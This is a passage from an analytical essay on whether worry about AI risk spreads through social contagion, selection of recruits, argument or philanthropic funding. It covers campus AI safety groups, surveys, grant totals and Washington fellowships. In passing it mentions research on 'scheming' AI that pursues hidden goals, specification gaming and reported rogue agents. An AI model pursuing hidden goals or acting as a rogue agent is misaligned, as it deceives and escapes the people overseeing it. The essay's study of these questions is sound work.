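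This overlap supports Roytburg and Miller's view that the barriers between the fields are more social and institutional than intellectual. It doesn't show which social process is responsible, because people who prefer colleagues like themselves would produce the same pattern. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh leave the study of the communities themselves to anthropologists and sociologists. Any map of the two fields also depends on what counts as safety. If the field accepted the broad definition that Harding and Kirk-Giannini discuss, many ethics papers would count as safety papers and the gap would shrink.

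Unlike these maps, *From Paperclips to Bombs* follows a discussion as events unfold. It covers 884 LessWrong posts from the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release. The researchers wrote example sentences for "abstract" risks, such as nanobots taking the Earth apart to make paperclips, and "tangible" risks, such as people tricking ChatGPT into producing harmful material. A program then scored how closely each post resembled each set. The discussion shifted towards tangible risks after ChatGPT came out, and slightly further after GPT-4. Most posters wrote about both kinds, so the shift didn't come from the forum splitting into rival groups.

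The forum's members were evidently paying attention to the technology, as the timing test predicts if they were reasoning from evidence. However, they could write about a different danger without becoming more or less worried, and people who copied one another's opinions could also change topics in response to the news.

### Publishing outside peer review

Roytburg and Miller leave out preprints, and co-authorship and conference records don't include conversations on LessWrong. An essay in Transformer describes how AI safety researchers came to do much of their work in such places. The essay is unusual because Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, is one of the largest donors in the network that the essay criticises.

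The essay also acknowledges the advantages of publishing outside peer review. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is like three years at the pace of frontier AI. Peer review in computer science is also often poor, since reviewers are unpaid and some use ChatGPT to write their reviews. LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, offer free access and detailed criticism within days. Machine learning researchers outside AI safety also release most of their work before peer review.

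The main drawback of avoiding the usual venues is that authors may never meet the people most likely to disagree with them. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, wrote in 2023 that safety researchers outside universities gave him three reasons for avoiding these venues: they were too busy, they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them. The last reason matters most for the contagion claim, because a flaw that an outsider would spot can go unnoticed for years if only colleagues read the argument. The Alignment Forum admits people whom existing members trust, and working on alignment professionally isn't enough to qualify.

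Some insiders think deference already affects the choice of research. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, calls the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model, "misguided". He attributes it to the sentiments of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers. If he is right, researchers copied a method, which they could have done whether or not they reasoned carefully about the danger. Language researchers also complain that newcomers to this work rediscover existing techniques, which suggests that the newcomers hadn't read enough outside their own circle.

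A more serious criticism concerns the evidence for the danger. In a 2025 paper that Transformer quotes, researchers compared studies of "scheming" AI, in which a model appears to pursue hidden goals, with studies of apes and language 50 years earlier. They warned that a close-knit group who expect AI to misbehave may read too much into its behaviour, as the ape researchers did with their animals. Such a shared bias in interpretation could mislead even people who had each examined the results for themselves. The critics want better experiments because they take the risk of scheming seriously.

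Pressure can also discourage people from voicing worry. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for discussing its downsides. Some of the worry inside such a company may therefore go unpublished.

People in the field disagree about whether forums can adequately replace journals. *Against EA Community Received Wisdom* argues that they can't, because nearly every academic discipline has adopted peer review and governments rely on it when they can. The organisers of *An Alignment Journal* plan a peer-reviewed venue, and say that some kinds of alignment research have no suitable pool of reviewers. Such a journal would help more with the outsider test if its reviewers had no ties to the network than if they all came from the same few organisations.

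Ahmed's own paper went through a similar process. It appeared in a special issue on power and AI, whose co-editor Jenna Burrell told Hendrix that the contributors reviewed one another's work. She had gathered papers that were struggling to find a publisher. Her co-editor, Jacob Metcalf, wanted the process to be supportive because earlier reviewers had complained that some of the papers were too negative about the computing community or generalised too much about people. Those papers had already had unsympathetic readers elsewhere, which a forum post may not have.

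## Reporting on campus groups and student recruitment

Ahmed's hypothetical student joins a campus group and ends up working on AI. Real students had done the same, and a journalist had already profiled one of them. In July 2023 Nitasha Tiku reported in The Washington Post that AI safety groups had formed on about 20 campuses in the United States and Europe within 18 months. She described clubs that taught students machine learning, ran reading groups and helped members find jobs in the field. Open Philanthropy paid many of the students who led them.

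### The Washington Post investigation

A new fellowship offered student leaders as much as $80,000 a year, plus health insurance and up to $100,000 for their group's expenses. At Stanford, Open Philanthropy had also awarded more than $1.5 million to Steve Luby, an epidemiologist, and Paul Edwards, who studies nuclear war and climate change. They used the money to start the Stanford Existential Risk Initiative, which sponsored a student group.

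The fellowship figures were upper limits. Open Philanthropy's *University Organizer Fellowship* lists about $6.8 million for 2022 to 2024, spread over more than 100 universities and local groups. That averages less than $70,000 per university or group for the whole period, and some of the money went to groups focused on effective altruism or rationality. Open Philanthropy told applicants that group expenses commonly ran from $2,000 to $40,000 a year.

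Tiku focused on Gabriel Mukobi, a 23-year-old who had helped to organise Stanford AI Alignment. *The Tree of Life*, Mukobi's 2022 plan for the group, depicted it as a tree. The soil was a wide pool of students, whom organisers would invite to an introductory session with free food and books. The roots were a "funnel", a reading group that organisers would use to find students who understood the ideas and wanted to work on them. Those who finished it and seemed promising to the organisers would move up the trunk, a "pipeline" of mentoring and research practice, to join professionals in the branches.

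Tiku quoted Mukobi's intention to "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors". In Mukobi's plan, that line follows a worry about the group's reputation among people who thought alignment was not worth working on. Read alone, it sounds like a plan to keep students away from anyone who might correct them, but Mukobi meant the policy to last until the group was better established, and he still intended to ask professors for a few minutes at the start of their classes. In June 2023, a month before Tiku's article, he added a note that the group had diverged significantly from some of these plans. The policy still disadvantaged students, because a skeptical AI professor is better placed than almost anyone to find weak arguments in the reading list.

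Other details in Tiku's article count against a simple story of contagion. Mukobi found it hard to believe that AI could wipe out humanity when he first heard the idea, during a gap year in the pandemic. He cared about farmed animals at the time. He then joined Stanford's effective altruism club, and in 2022 rapid advances in AI made the warnings seem prescient to him. He met worried people and saw new evidence within a couple of years, so the timing test can't show which mattered more.

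Tiku also found that Luby seemed persuaded, and he told her that nobody had to "drink the EA Kool-Aid" to have genuine concerns. Luby had some ties to the movement, since he held a grant from its main funder and taught students who worried about AI. But Edwards shared the grant and the teaching, and he still considered climate change a bigger threat. Asked whether AI could take over all the computers it would need to end humanity, he said "Not happening". ChatGPT convinced him only that there should be room to think about AI safety. Two colleagues with the same funder reached different conclusions, which is hard to explain if the money determined their beliefs.

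### Campus groups since 2023

The $80,000 figure for undergraduate organisers is out of date. In January 2025 Open Philanthropy stopped paying stipends to undergraduates and referred effective altruism groups to another funder. That July it handed its support for AI safety groups to Kairos, a nonprofit that trains people for the field. Kairos offered each group an initial $500, with more later based on a budget, and offered stipends only to selected graduate students. Open Philanthropy said it still thought student groups did extremely valuable work.

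The programmes grew anyway. Kairos (2026) reported that its support scheme for campus organisers had grown from 15 people a semester to more than 100. Part of that increase must come from the handover, when it took on groups that Open Philanthropy had funded. Applications to its research mentoring programme, SPAR, rose from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months, and many applicants said recent events, such as the attack on Hugging Face, had triggered their interest. Under the timing test, this would count as evidence of shared reasoning. But applicants to a selective programme have a motive to give a topical reason, and the organisers noticed that many of the extra applications were weaker.

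Many groups begin with a course based on AGI Safety Fundamentals, a curriculum by Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. In autumn 2022 the Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment extended the course to ten weekly two-hour meetings, so that students could read the papers there before discussing them. Favourite topics included specification gaming, in which a system follows its designers' literal instructions in a way that defeats their purpose.

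*Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* (2026) gives the fullest recent figures for a single campus. The table combines the group's autumn and spring courses and lists them beside the Harvard and MIT courses.

| Course | Applied | Admitted | Still attending at the last count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard and MIT, introductory, 2022 | over 230 | about 130 | about 60 (46%) |
| Harvard and MIT, governance, 2022 | not given | 15 | 14 (93%) |
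| Georgia Tech, technical, 2025–26 | 238 | about 126 | about 50% |
| Georgia Tech, policy, 2025–26 | 121 | about 43 | about 85% |

About half the students on the technical courses left, so a campus group can't count on converting everyone who attends. More than 15 Georgia Tech members got paid fellowships or full-time jobs in the field that year. The group also met one-to-one with about eight professors, and more than six verbally committed to helping set up a research centre. Mukobi's plan had postponed outreach to professors.

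34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time*, an April 2026 feature from the University of Pennsylvania, describes the lapse and revival of Penn's effective altruism club. By 2024 its previous organisers had graduated or taken leave "to do AI safety". Hazem Hassan, a new student who had discovered effective altruism at school, joined the club's online workspace and found nobody there. He revived the club himself and read the movement's forums at length, and his dread of AI grew as he did so.

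A forecasting paper affected Hassan most. According to 34th Street Magazine, even skeptical forecasters with excellent records gave a 7.6% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, meaning either the death of more than half of humanity or a collapse in average happiness. Hassan compared this to guessing a number from one to 13, with half of everybody dying if he picked the wrong one. His comparison leaves out the collapse in happiness, so it overstates the chance of mass death. He was responding to evidence from outside his club, but he was also deferring to the forecasters, and their estimate is only as good as their reasons for it.

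### Selection, argument and social reward

The share of a club's members who are worried about AI can rise over a year even if no member changes their mind. The Harvard and MIT course enrolled 130 students, and 60 finished. The organisers did not report what students believed on the first day, but suppose that 40 of the 130 already feared an AI catastrophe. If 36 of those 40 finished, along with 24 of the other 90, the worried share would have risen from 31% to 60% purely through selection.

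Some organisers deliberately select whom to recruit. Mukobi recommended early reading as a way for newcomers to test their fit for the field, which he summed up as "do they buy the arguments?" Members of Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative who won competitive fellowships, or seemed likely to stay in the field, had almost all shown interest early. This is consistent with selection, but the organisers also advised other groups to invest most of their time in promising people, so early enthusiasts may have done well partly because they got more attention. *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, a review of the group's previous year, found that about half the entrants to its hackathon track later took the introductory course or became engaged members, but people who give up a weekend to test language models were probably curious already.

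Students leave for many reasons besides disbelief. The Harvard and MIT organisers blamed a late start at MIT, the lack of an office there, and readings that took too long to reach the technical material. One student on the Atlas Fellowship, a Berkeley summer programme for teenagers, later avoided the community. She told 34th Street Magazine that men there had repeatedly challenged her views on women's equality. If students who have such experiences also tend to doubt the danger, their leaving makes the remaining group look more convinced.

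Arguments changed some students' minds. Evan Osgood, now a student at Penn, heard alignment researchers speak at Atlas in the summer before his last year of school and became convinced that alignment was a serious problem. *Reflections on building an AI policy student group* describes how the founder of a George Washington University group slowly came to believe in AGI over 2024 through reading and an online course. That belief led the student to start the group at a time when the university had no other student group focused on AI.

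Arguments also failed to persuade many members. An organiser at the University of Southern California, replying to the Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment, said that "a good chunk" of members were still not convinced that AI threatened human survival this century. They evidently enjoyed the technical work without sharing the usual motive for it. The organiser planned to spend more time on the case for the danger, and Georgia Tech later changed its course in a similar direction. Neither would have needed to make these changes if belonging to such a group were enough to transmit the worry.

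Social reward is the hardest influence to measure because it accompanies all the others. The Atlas Fellowship flew Osgood to Berkeley, housed him with other ambitious teenagers and offered scholarships of up to $50,000. Harvard's organisers recruited through friendship networks. More students dropped out at MIT, and the organisers thought this might be because fewer groups of friends took part together there. Samuel Ratnam, who attended Atlas and a similar programme called Non-Trivial, told 34th Street Magazine that Non-Trivial's worksheets felt like they "indoctrinate you into an ideology". He later returned to help run it and tried to persuade others. Yet he does more than repeat a slogan, since he can give specific reasons for his concern, such as terrorists using AI to design a pathogen.

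Social pressure can also drive people away. Crystal Lin, co-president of the University of Toronto's effective altruism club, had grant money and mentors whom she found "proselytize-y". She quit because she disliked how instrumental she felt. Her account supports the critics' description of the pressure, but it also shows that a student with money and status could leave.

Bergal and Zabel, writing for the funder in *Announcing Open Phil's University Group Organizer and Century Fellowships* (2022), worried that generous pay would attract organisers who only pretended to share its goals. Such people would add to the concern a group expresses in public without believing in the danger themselves. Anonymous surveys could detect this if students trusted that organisers would never see their answers.

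### What the surveys asked

Several organisations have asked people how they entered the field. According to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, the funder's team surveyed a few hundred people in 2020 and again in 2023. Respondents included employees of AI companies, staff of policy and research groups, and promising newcomers. They listed, without prompting, the four influences that had mattered most to their careers. These could be anything from a partner to "inherent curiosity".

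Bergal and Zabel reported that, in the funder's research, effective altruism's local and student groups received 6% to 7% of the credit that respondents gave to sources connected with the movement. Student groups received about two-thirds to three-quarters of that share, or roughly 4% to 5% of the credit. This is a small share for something that critics treat as a main way the worry spreads, although the calculation leaves out influences from outside the movement. The funder valued the groups because many of the people it considered most useful named one among their top influences.

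Surveys like these measure careers among people who stayed, so they miss students who took the course, found the arguments weak and chose other careers. Respondents can also misremember, and naming a club as an influence doesn't show whether it supplied an argument, a friend or a job offer. *How to become an AI safety researcher*, based on interviews with eleven researchers, has the same limitation. All eleven were at least slightly familiar with effective altruism or rationalism, which supports the exposure thesis. Three named *Superintelligence* as especially influential, and three named the writing of 80,000 Hours.

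Surveys of course participants come closer. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* includes answers from 61 people who took AGI Safety Fundamentals, but the question was what they would do next. Most planned to look for a job, internship or fellowship. A commenter on the analysis mentioned more relevant data, including attitudes before and after hackathons called Alignment Jams and a survey of 70 people about what had "converted" them, and offered to share the results privately. Kairos also surveys participants before and after its programmes, and cites the unpublished answers as a reason to think that it changed their careers.

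In a useful study, researchers would ask every student the same questions on the first day, at the end and a year later, and keep following those who dropped out. The three processes should produce different patterns in the results.

| Process | Each student's concern during the course | Students who drop out | A year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Changes little | Were less worried from the start | Little further change |
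| Argument | Rises with the material read, and students can explain why | Change in proportion to what they read | Lasts even among students who lost touch with the group |
| Social reward | Rises most among students who gain friends, status or work | Change little, or soon return to their first view | Fades among students who lost touch with the group |

The study would need a comparison group as well as before-and-after answers, because alarming news might raise concern across the whole campus. An admissions lottery would provide that group. Georgia Tech had enough applicants for a lottery, since it accepted about 58 of 150 for its autumn technical course and turned away several excellent people for lack of room. A third group could receive the readings without the meetings, mentors or free food, which would help to separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of social contact.

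A study at one campus would be too small. With 60 students in each group, chance alone could easily produce a difference of 18 percentage points in the share who were worried. With 500 in each group, that margin would shrink to about six points, but several universities would have to pool their results to reach that number. SPAR has enough applicants, but most of them are already interested in AI safety, so studying them would reveal little about how that interest began.

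### Organisers' replies

Organisers can fairly reply that every field recruits students. Banks, consulting firms and technology companies hold campus events with free food and pay their interns far more than a reading group does. Mukobi's plan listed these industries as the usual destination of students who never hear about alignment, and Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative told other groups to look as professional as the prestigious careers they compete with. The reply shows that recruitment isn't sinister in itself. It gives less support to using the field's size as evidence of danger, because a bank doesn't ask its recruits to accept a disputed prediction about human survival. Graduates' agreement with that prediction becomes weaker evidence for outsiders as courses screen more heavily for it.

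Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, told Tiku that the funder backed this work because others neglected it as speculative. He compared it to preparing for pandemics, which many people had also regarded as theoretical before the coronavirus. The comparison explains why a donor might pay to create interest in a subject. But neglected warnings that came true are easier to remember than those that did not.

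Mukobi's emails to Stanford students promised free bubble tea and mentioned human extinction, but not effective altruism or longtermism, the philosophy behind much of the funding. A critic could call this concealment. Mukobi said that working on alignment doesn't require an effective altruist's outlook, and that many suitable students disliked the movement. Bergal and Zabel similarly argued that anyone can want to prevent human extinction, "no fancy philosophy needed". They are right that the philosophy is optional, but students might still want to know who is paying, as they would if an oil company sponsored an event on climate science.

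Groups can also answer the charge of indoctrination by giving critics a hearing. The Global Challenges Project, which runs free workshops for students, told visitors to its homepage, "You're right to be skeptical of these claims". Bergal and Zabel put truth-seeking and open-mindedness first among the qualities they wanted in an organiser, ahead of ambition. They had offered funding to 47 of the 78 organisers they had assessed. These statements show good intentions, but a reading group that assigns critics does more to answer the charge, provided that it picks strong critics and still invites members who side with them to the retreat.

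Academics have become somewhat less suspicious of the recruiters. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, compared the old attitude to distrust of someone who wants to "recruit you to their religion", but told Transformer that AI safety had become a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. In 2023 Edwards was already looking forward to "a regular Stanford class" on alignment, taught by a new postdoctoral fellow and not run by students or outside experts. Students could study the arguments there, and be graded on them, without joining a club.

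## Grant records and what money can explain

Stanford would pay for a regular class out of its budget, but private donors pay for much of the rest of the AI safety field. Several of them publish lists of their grants, with the recipients and amounts. These lists are good evidence of how the field grew, but weaker evidence of why people in it are worried.

### Who paid, and how much

Critics mostly write about four sources of money. Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, finance Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Jaan Tallinn, who made his fortune at Skype, is the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund made grants for a few months in 2022. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave a very large amount of another cryptocurrency in 2021 to the Future of Life Institute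 (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk.

*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* adds up the entries in the funders' databases through the end of 2024. By this count, Open Philanthropy had spent about $336 million on AI safety since 2017, or 12% of everything it gave away. The SFF had spent about $53 million since 2019, and the Future Fund about $32 million. The count covers research on extreme risks from advanced AI and leaves out work on bias, privacy and jobs, most academic grants, the AI companies' own safety teams and Buterin's gift to FLI.

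The sums were small until recently. The Centre for Effective Altruism estimated that the world spent about $9 million on AI safety in 2017. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

One donor has provided more than half of the money that these counts cover.

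| Year | Largest donor (Open Philanthropy, later Coefficient Giving) | All donors counted | Largest donor's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $46 million | about $80 million | about 57% |
| 2025 | $400 million | about $550 million | about 72% |
| 2026 (expected) | $1 billion | about $1.8 billion | about 56% |

The first row adds together three funds from the *Overview*: Open Philanthropy, the SFF and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants and gets much of its money from Open Philanthropy. The other two rows come from *AI safety funder bulletin*, a list of eleven funders that relies partly on estimates and may count some grants twice. Coefficient Giving's share should fall in 2026 because two other donors are growing quickly: Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy people on their giving, and the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI.

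Any total depends heavily on what it includes. Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* puts the technical AI safety team's spending at roughly $25 million. The funder's later figure of $168 million for 2024 also covers security and field-building. The funder counts a grant when it promises the money, even if the recipient, like the research group Epoch AI, will spend it over three years. Some grants are also hard to classify, so a critic could count all of a grant as AI money when a defender would count none of it. For example, Open Philanthropy's database lists $23.2 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports a movement that works on malaria and farmed animals as well as AI.

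### Fellows in Washington

A small grant can have a large effect if it pays for staff in the right offices. In October 2023, Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created in 2022, and nearly $3 million was set aside for the first group. The three senators closest to Majority Leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for advanced AI, had one who had come straight from OpenAI.

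Bordelon also traced grants to the think tanks that advise Congress. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) received $55 million before its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. The RAND Corporation received more than $15 million in the spring of 2023, which its chief executive, Jason Matheny, could spend at his discretion. Open Philanthropy's database lists a $5 million gift to RAND on the same terms.

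Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, told Politico that the fellowship did not pursue particular policy goals, screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct fellows to particular congressional offices. Mike Levine, speaking for Open Philanthropy, said that the funder had taken no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows. Bordelon found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy invited candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but also said that the programme valued ideological diversity and did not expect candidates to hold any particular worldview. RAND and CSET said that donors had no influence over their conclusions.

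According to these replies, the donor didn't give orders. But a donor has little need to give orders if it can choose people who already agree with it. Politico calls Matheny a luminary of effective altruism, and he was CSET's founding director before he led RAND. The RAND grants can't explain how he came to his views, but they gave him more staff to act on them.

The critics Bordelon interviewed were more worried about what Congress would neglect. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that lawmakers would overlook bias and misinformation, and that licences would protect the largest companies from competitors. Levine answered that strict rules for the most powerful models would burden those same companies. They disagree about policy, and either could be right whether or not anyone had copied a belief.

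Politico's findings give a glimpse of how concern can pass from a funded researcher to a politician. Senator Mitt Romney heard testimony from several witnesses, among them Jeff Alstott of RAND, and said it "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". The word "underscored" suggests he was already frightened. *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a later article in the series, reports that more than half a dozen skeptical researchers thought the funded staff were skewing how policymakers discussed AI safety. That is plausible, and it could happen without any policymaker changing their mind about the danger, because staff help decide which subjects reach the agenda.

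The programme has since grown. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republican members of Congress and six with Democrats, and the conservative Heritage Foundation had also taken some fellows.

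### How the total passes $1 billion

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, has mapped hundreds of organisations in what she calls the "AI existential risk ecosystem". In *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, the Fortune journalist Eva Roytburg (2025) reports that Weiss-Blatt traces much of their money to Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried. Weiss-Blatt puts the total at more than $1 billion and concludes that the ecosystem is "a top down one". Matthew Adelstein, a student who blogs about effective altruism, told Fortune that the reality was "more fragmented and less sinister". The map can't settle this, because it shows payments but not whether the donor or the nonprofit was worried first.

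Weiss-Blatt explained her total in a post on X, which the link collection *Test Information Space* preserves. She took two earlier summaries of public data, which came to $500 million and $883 million, and added the $665 million gift to FLI to each. The sums are $1.165 billion and $1.548 billion, which she gives as $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. Neither summary passes $1 billion without the gift, which makes up 57% of the lower total.

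Her addition is right, and the $500 million is credible too, since the four funds in the *Overview* come to about $430 million by the end of 2024 on a narrow definition. But she adds grants made over many years to the value of tokens that one organisation received in 2021 and could spend whenever it liked. The price of such tokens is also volatile. *Vitalik Warns of 'Authoritarian' Outcomes in AI Lobbying* (2026) gives a figure of $500 million in its account of Buterin's quarrel with FLI. Buterin made the largest single gift in the total but had lost control of the message. He said in March 2026 that he was no longer aligned with the institute, and that its direction had diverged from the plans it first showed him.

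An essay that UnHerd published in early 2026 combined Weiss-Blatt's argument about funding with the claim of contagion. It asked how much of a new wave of excitement and dread about AI came from "social contagion", and said that people and organisations aligned with effective altruism were the largest sponsor of the idea that a transformation is approaching. Its evidence of contagion was a post about AI by the start-up founder Matt Shumer, which had 70 million page views, and a departing Anthropic researcher's warning, which had more than 13 million. But view counts don't show how many readers believed the posts, and some must have thought they were nonsense. The essay also treats Shumer's enthusiasm and the researcher's fear as one belief, although a person can think AI is powerful without thinking it will kill anyone.

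UnHerd cites Weiss-Blatt's 2023 estimate of $500 million and adds that the figure "has since doubled". Her own total more than doubled because she included a gift from 2021. Coefficient Giving's new grant commitments for 2024 and 2025 come to $519 million, which would also roughly double the original estimate, so the essay's figure is about right. But the essay offers no evidence that any of this money paid for the viral posts or persuaded the people who wrote them.

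Some published totals are much larger. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes a New York Post article about a Bull Moose Project report that puts spending by a network of donors around Coefficient Giving at $5.9 billion so far. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Coefficient Giving has directed only about $7 billion to all its causes since 2014. A large part of that went to global health, so the $5.9 billion can hardly consist of AI grants alone.

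### Paying for belief, for work and for attention

The money thesis can mean that donors paid people to believe in the danger, paid people who already believed in it to work on it, or paid to publicize it. Grant records contain plenty of evidence for the last two and very little for the first.

To show that money bought belief, a critic would need to find people who were unworried, took a grant and then became worried because of it. Paul Edwards, the unconvinced Stanford grantee, is a counterexample. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, comes closer to fitting the charge. He joined more than a decade ago to work on global public health and was at first skeptical of the focus on AI, but he now thinks the early bets look good in hindsight. In Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, he says events have borne out his colleagues'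 predictions. Those events or those colleagues may have changed his mind. His salary is a less likely cause, since the organisation also employed people to work on health.

Paying people who already believe in the risk to work on it has had a much clearer effect. Redwood Research, whose chief scientist helped to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, received a grant of about $36.6 million in November 2025. Berger told Semafor that such organisations "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2025) describes the training programme MATS, which admits 4–7% of applicants, takes around 100 scholars a year and reports that over 80% of its alumni now work full-time in AI safety and security. Few people would apply unless they were already interested in the subject.

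This kind of spending can make a belief look far more common than it is. Imagine 1,000 computer scientists, of whom 100 fear an AI catastrophe. Without grants, one in twenty in each group writes about the subject, which gives five worried authors and 45 unworried ones. Donors then pay another 60 of the worried scientists to write full-time. The worried share of authors rises from 10% to 59%, although nobody has changed their mind. An outsider who judges expert opinion by reading the literature would greatly overestimate how many experts are worried, even if every author had reasoned independently.

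Donors have also paid for publicity. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes the video campaign of ControlAI, a group that wants the public to know about the danger. The videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 drew just over 8,000 views in total. One paid collaboration with a YouTube creator drew 1.6 million, and an episode of the science show SciShow that it sponsored drew 1.8 million. Some viewers will have heard the argument for the first time because someone paid for the slot. View counts can't show whether those viewers weighed it carefully or simply trusted a presenter they liked.

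Readers are less likely to know who is paying when grants fund journalism. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reports that the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism places reporters at outlets such as Bloomberg, TIME and the Guardian and pays their salaries. The center's donors include Open Philanthropy, FLI and the SFF. Even if editors keep full control of what they print, an extra reporter on a subject usually means more stories about it.

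### Who was worried before the money came

Weiss-Blatt herself collected some of the best evidence that the concern came before the grants, which counts against the claim that grants created it. Her Techdirt article *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* quotes forum posts that leading effective altruists wrote well before 2016, when Open Philanthropy made AI a priority. In 2012 William MacAskill wrote that new members tended to start with poverty or animal suffering, then heard the arguments about existential risk and were often convinced. In 2011 a high-school student remarked that a careers organisation linked to the movement always talked about "lives saved". An influential member replied that this was the right public face, and that committed members could hear about existential risk.

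Weiss-Blatt concludes that the movement used malaria nets as bait. The reply to the student supports her, at least for some leaders, and newcomers had good reason to feel misled. The reply also supports the exposure thesis, because people who came to help the poor encountered the worry through their new friends. But it counts against the idea that large grants created the worry, since the leaders already held it and donors later paid to expand it. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grants on AI policy, similarly recalls that writings about AI risk had influenced many people in the field years before those people did their most useful work.

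Losing money is a harder test of belief than receiving it. When FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, grantees had to return many of the donations they had received after 11 August. Anyone who worried only for the sake of a grant should then have lost interest. Nobody seems to have surveyed the grantees, so the evidence is thin. The *Overview* shows that AI Impacts, which surveys researchers about the future of AI, received $250,000 from the Future Fund in 2022 and $341,000 from the SFF in 2023. It evidently kept working, but because it soon found another donor, we can't tell what its staff would have thought without one.

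Some groups have continued without the largest donor. Good Ventures stopped funding the rationalist community, including LessWrong and Yudkowsky's institute, and neither became noticeably calmer about AI. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now*, an appeal to other donors, says that the Center for AI Safety was receiving nothing from Open Philanthropy and that METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had received nothing recently. Both continued their work. The Center for AI Safety and its political arm received $2.7 million from the SFF, so they still had a funder who shared their fears, but they did not depend on one particular funder's approval.

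Funded researchers do publish dissent. Some Horizon fellows have written essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI, according to the Washington Examiner, and Open Philanthropy's 2023 essay contest gave prizes to reassuring answers. These cases rule out a strict requirement to agree but not a milder pressure, because nobody can count the essays that researchers decided not to write while waiting for a grant renewal. Public grant databases also leave out rejected applicants, who might have included more skeptics. A funder could investigate whether grants affect researchers' views by anonymously surveying applicants a few years after they narrowly won or narrowly missed a grant, then comparing the two groups.

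### The money on the other side

The AI safety field's budget is small beside the industry's. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on lobbying the federal government in 2022. That sum covers lobbying on every subject, but it is about 1.5 times what Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety worldwide in 2023, and about 23 times the first Horizon grant. OpenAI and Anthropic had together raised more than $18 billion from investors by January 2025, over 50 times Open Philanthropy's total spending on AI safety up to then. UnHerd's own figures show a wider gap, with an estimated $3 trillion for data centres against about $1 billion for raising alarm about AI.

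The AI industry spends far more than the donors who fund AI safety, so if spending determined belief, almost everyone would be an optimist. That comparison is a little unfair to the critics, because most of the industry's money goes to chips and electricity rather than persuasion. A few million dollars can also achieve a great deal in a field with no other funders. One interviewee in Politico's later article called the money for AI policy fellows and staff "overwhelmingly lopsided" in favour of the worried side. But other donor-funded causes receive much more than AI safety does. Coefficient Giving puts philanthropic spending on climate change at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, at least 16 times what the funders in the *Bulletin* gave to AI safety in 2025.

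The two sides' money also overlaps. Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021, though he told Politico that any returns would go to his philanthropic work. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, which Levine described as support for safety research, not a purchase of shares. The overlap will probably grow. TNW reports an estimate that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees together hold about $370 billion in philanthropic assets, whose value rises and falls with the companies. If researchers echo their donors' views, as some critics think, the field should criticize AI companies less as this money arrives. Anyone could check this by comparing grant records from the next few years with what the grantees publish.

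## Astroturfing and “doomer cult” charges in political fights over AI

People have suspected AI companies of profiting from warnings about AI since at least June 2023, when the investor Marc Andreessen published an essay called *Why AI Will Save the World*. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI start-ups. He borrowed an idea that economists use to explain Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking was sinful, and bootleggers supported it because it freed them from legal competitors. Andreessen thought that some people who warn about AI are Baptists, who sincerely believe what they say. He counted as bootleggers the chief executives who want the government to license a few large companies, and the professionals who "are paid to be doomers". He also wrote that the fear of AI had turned into a cult.

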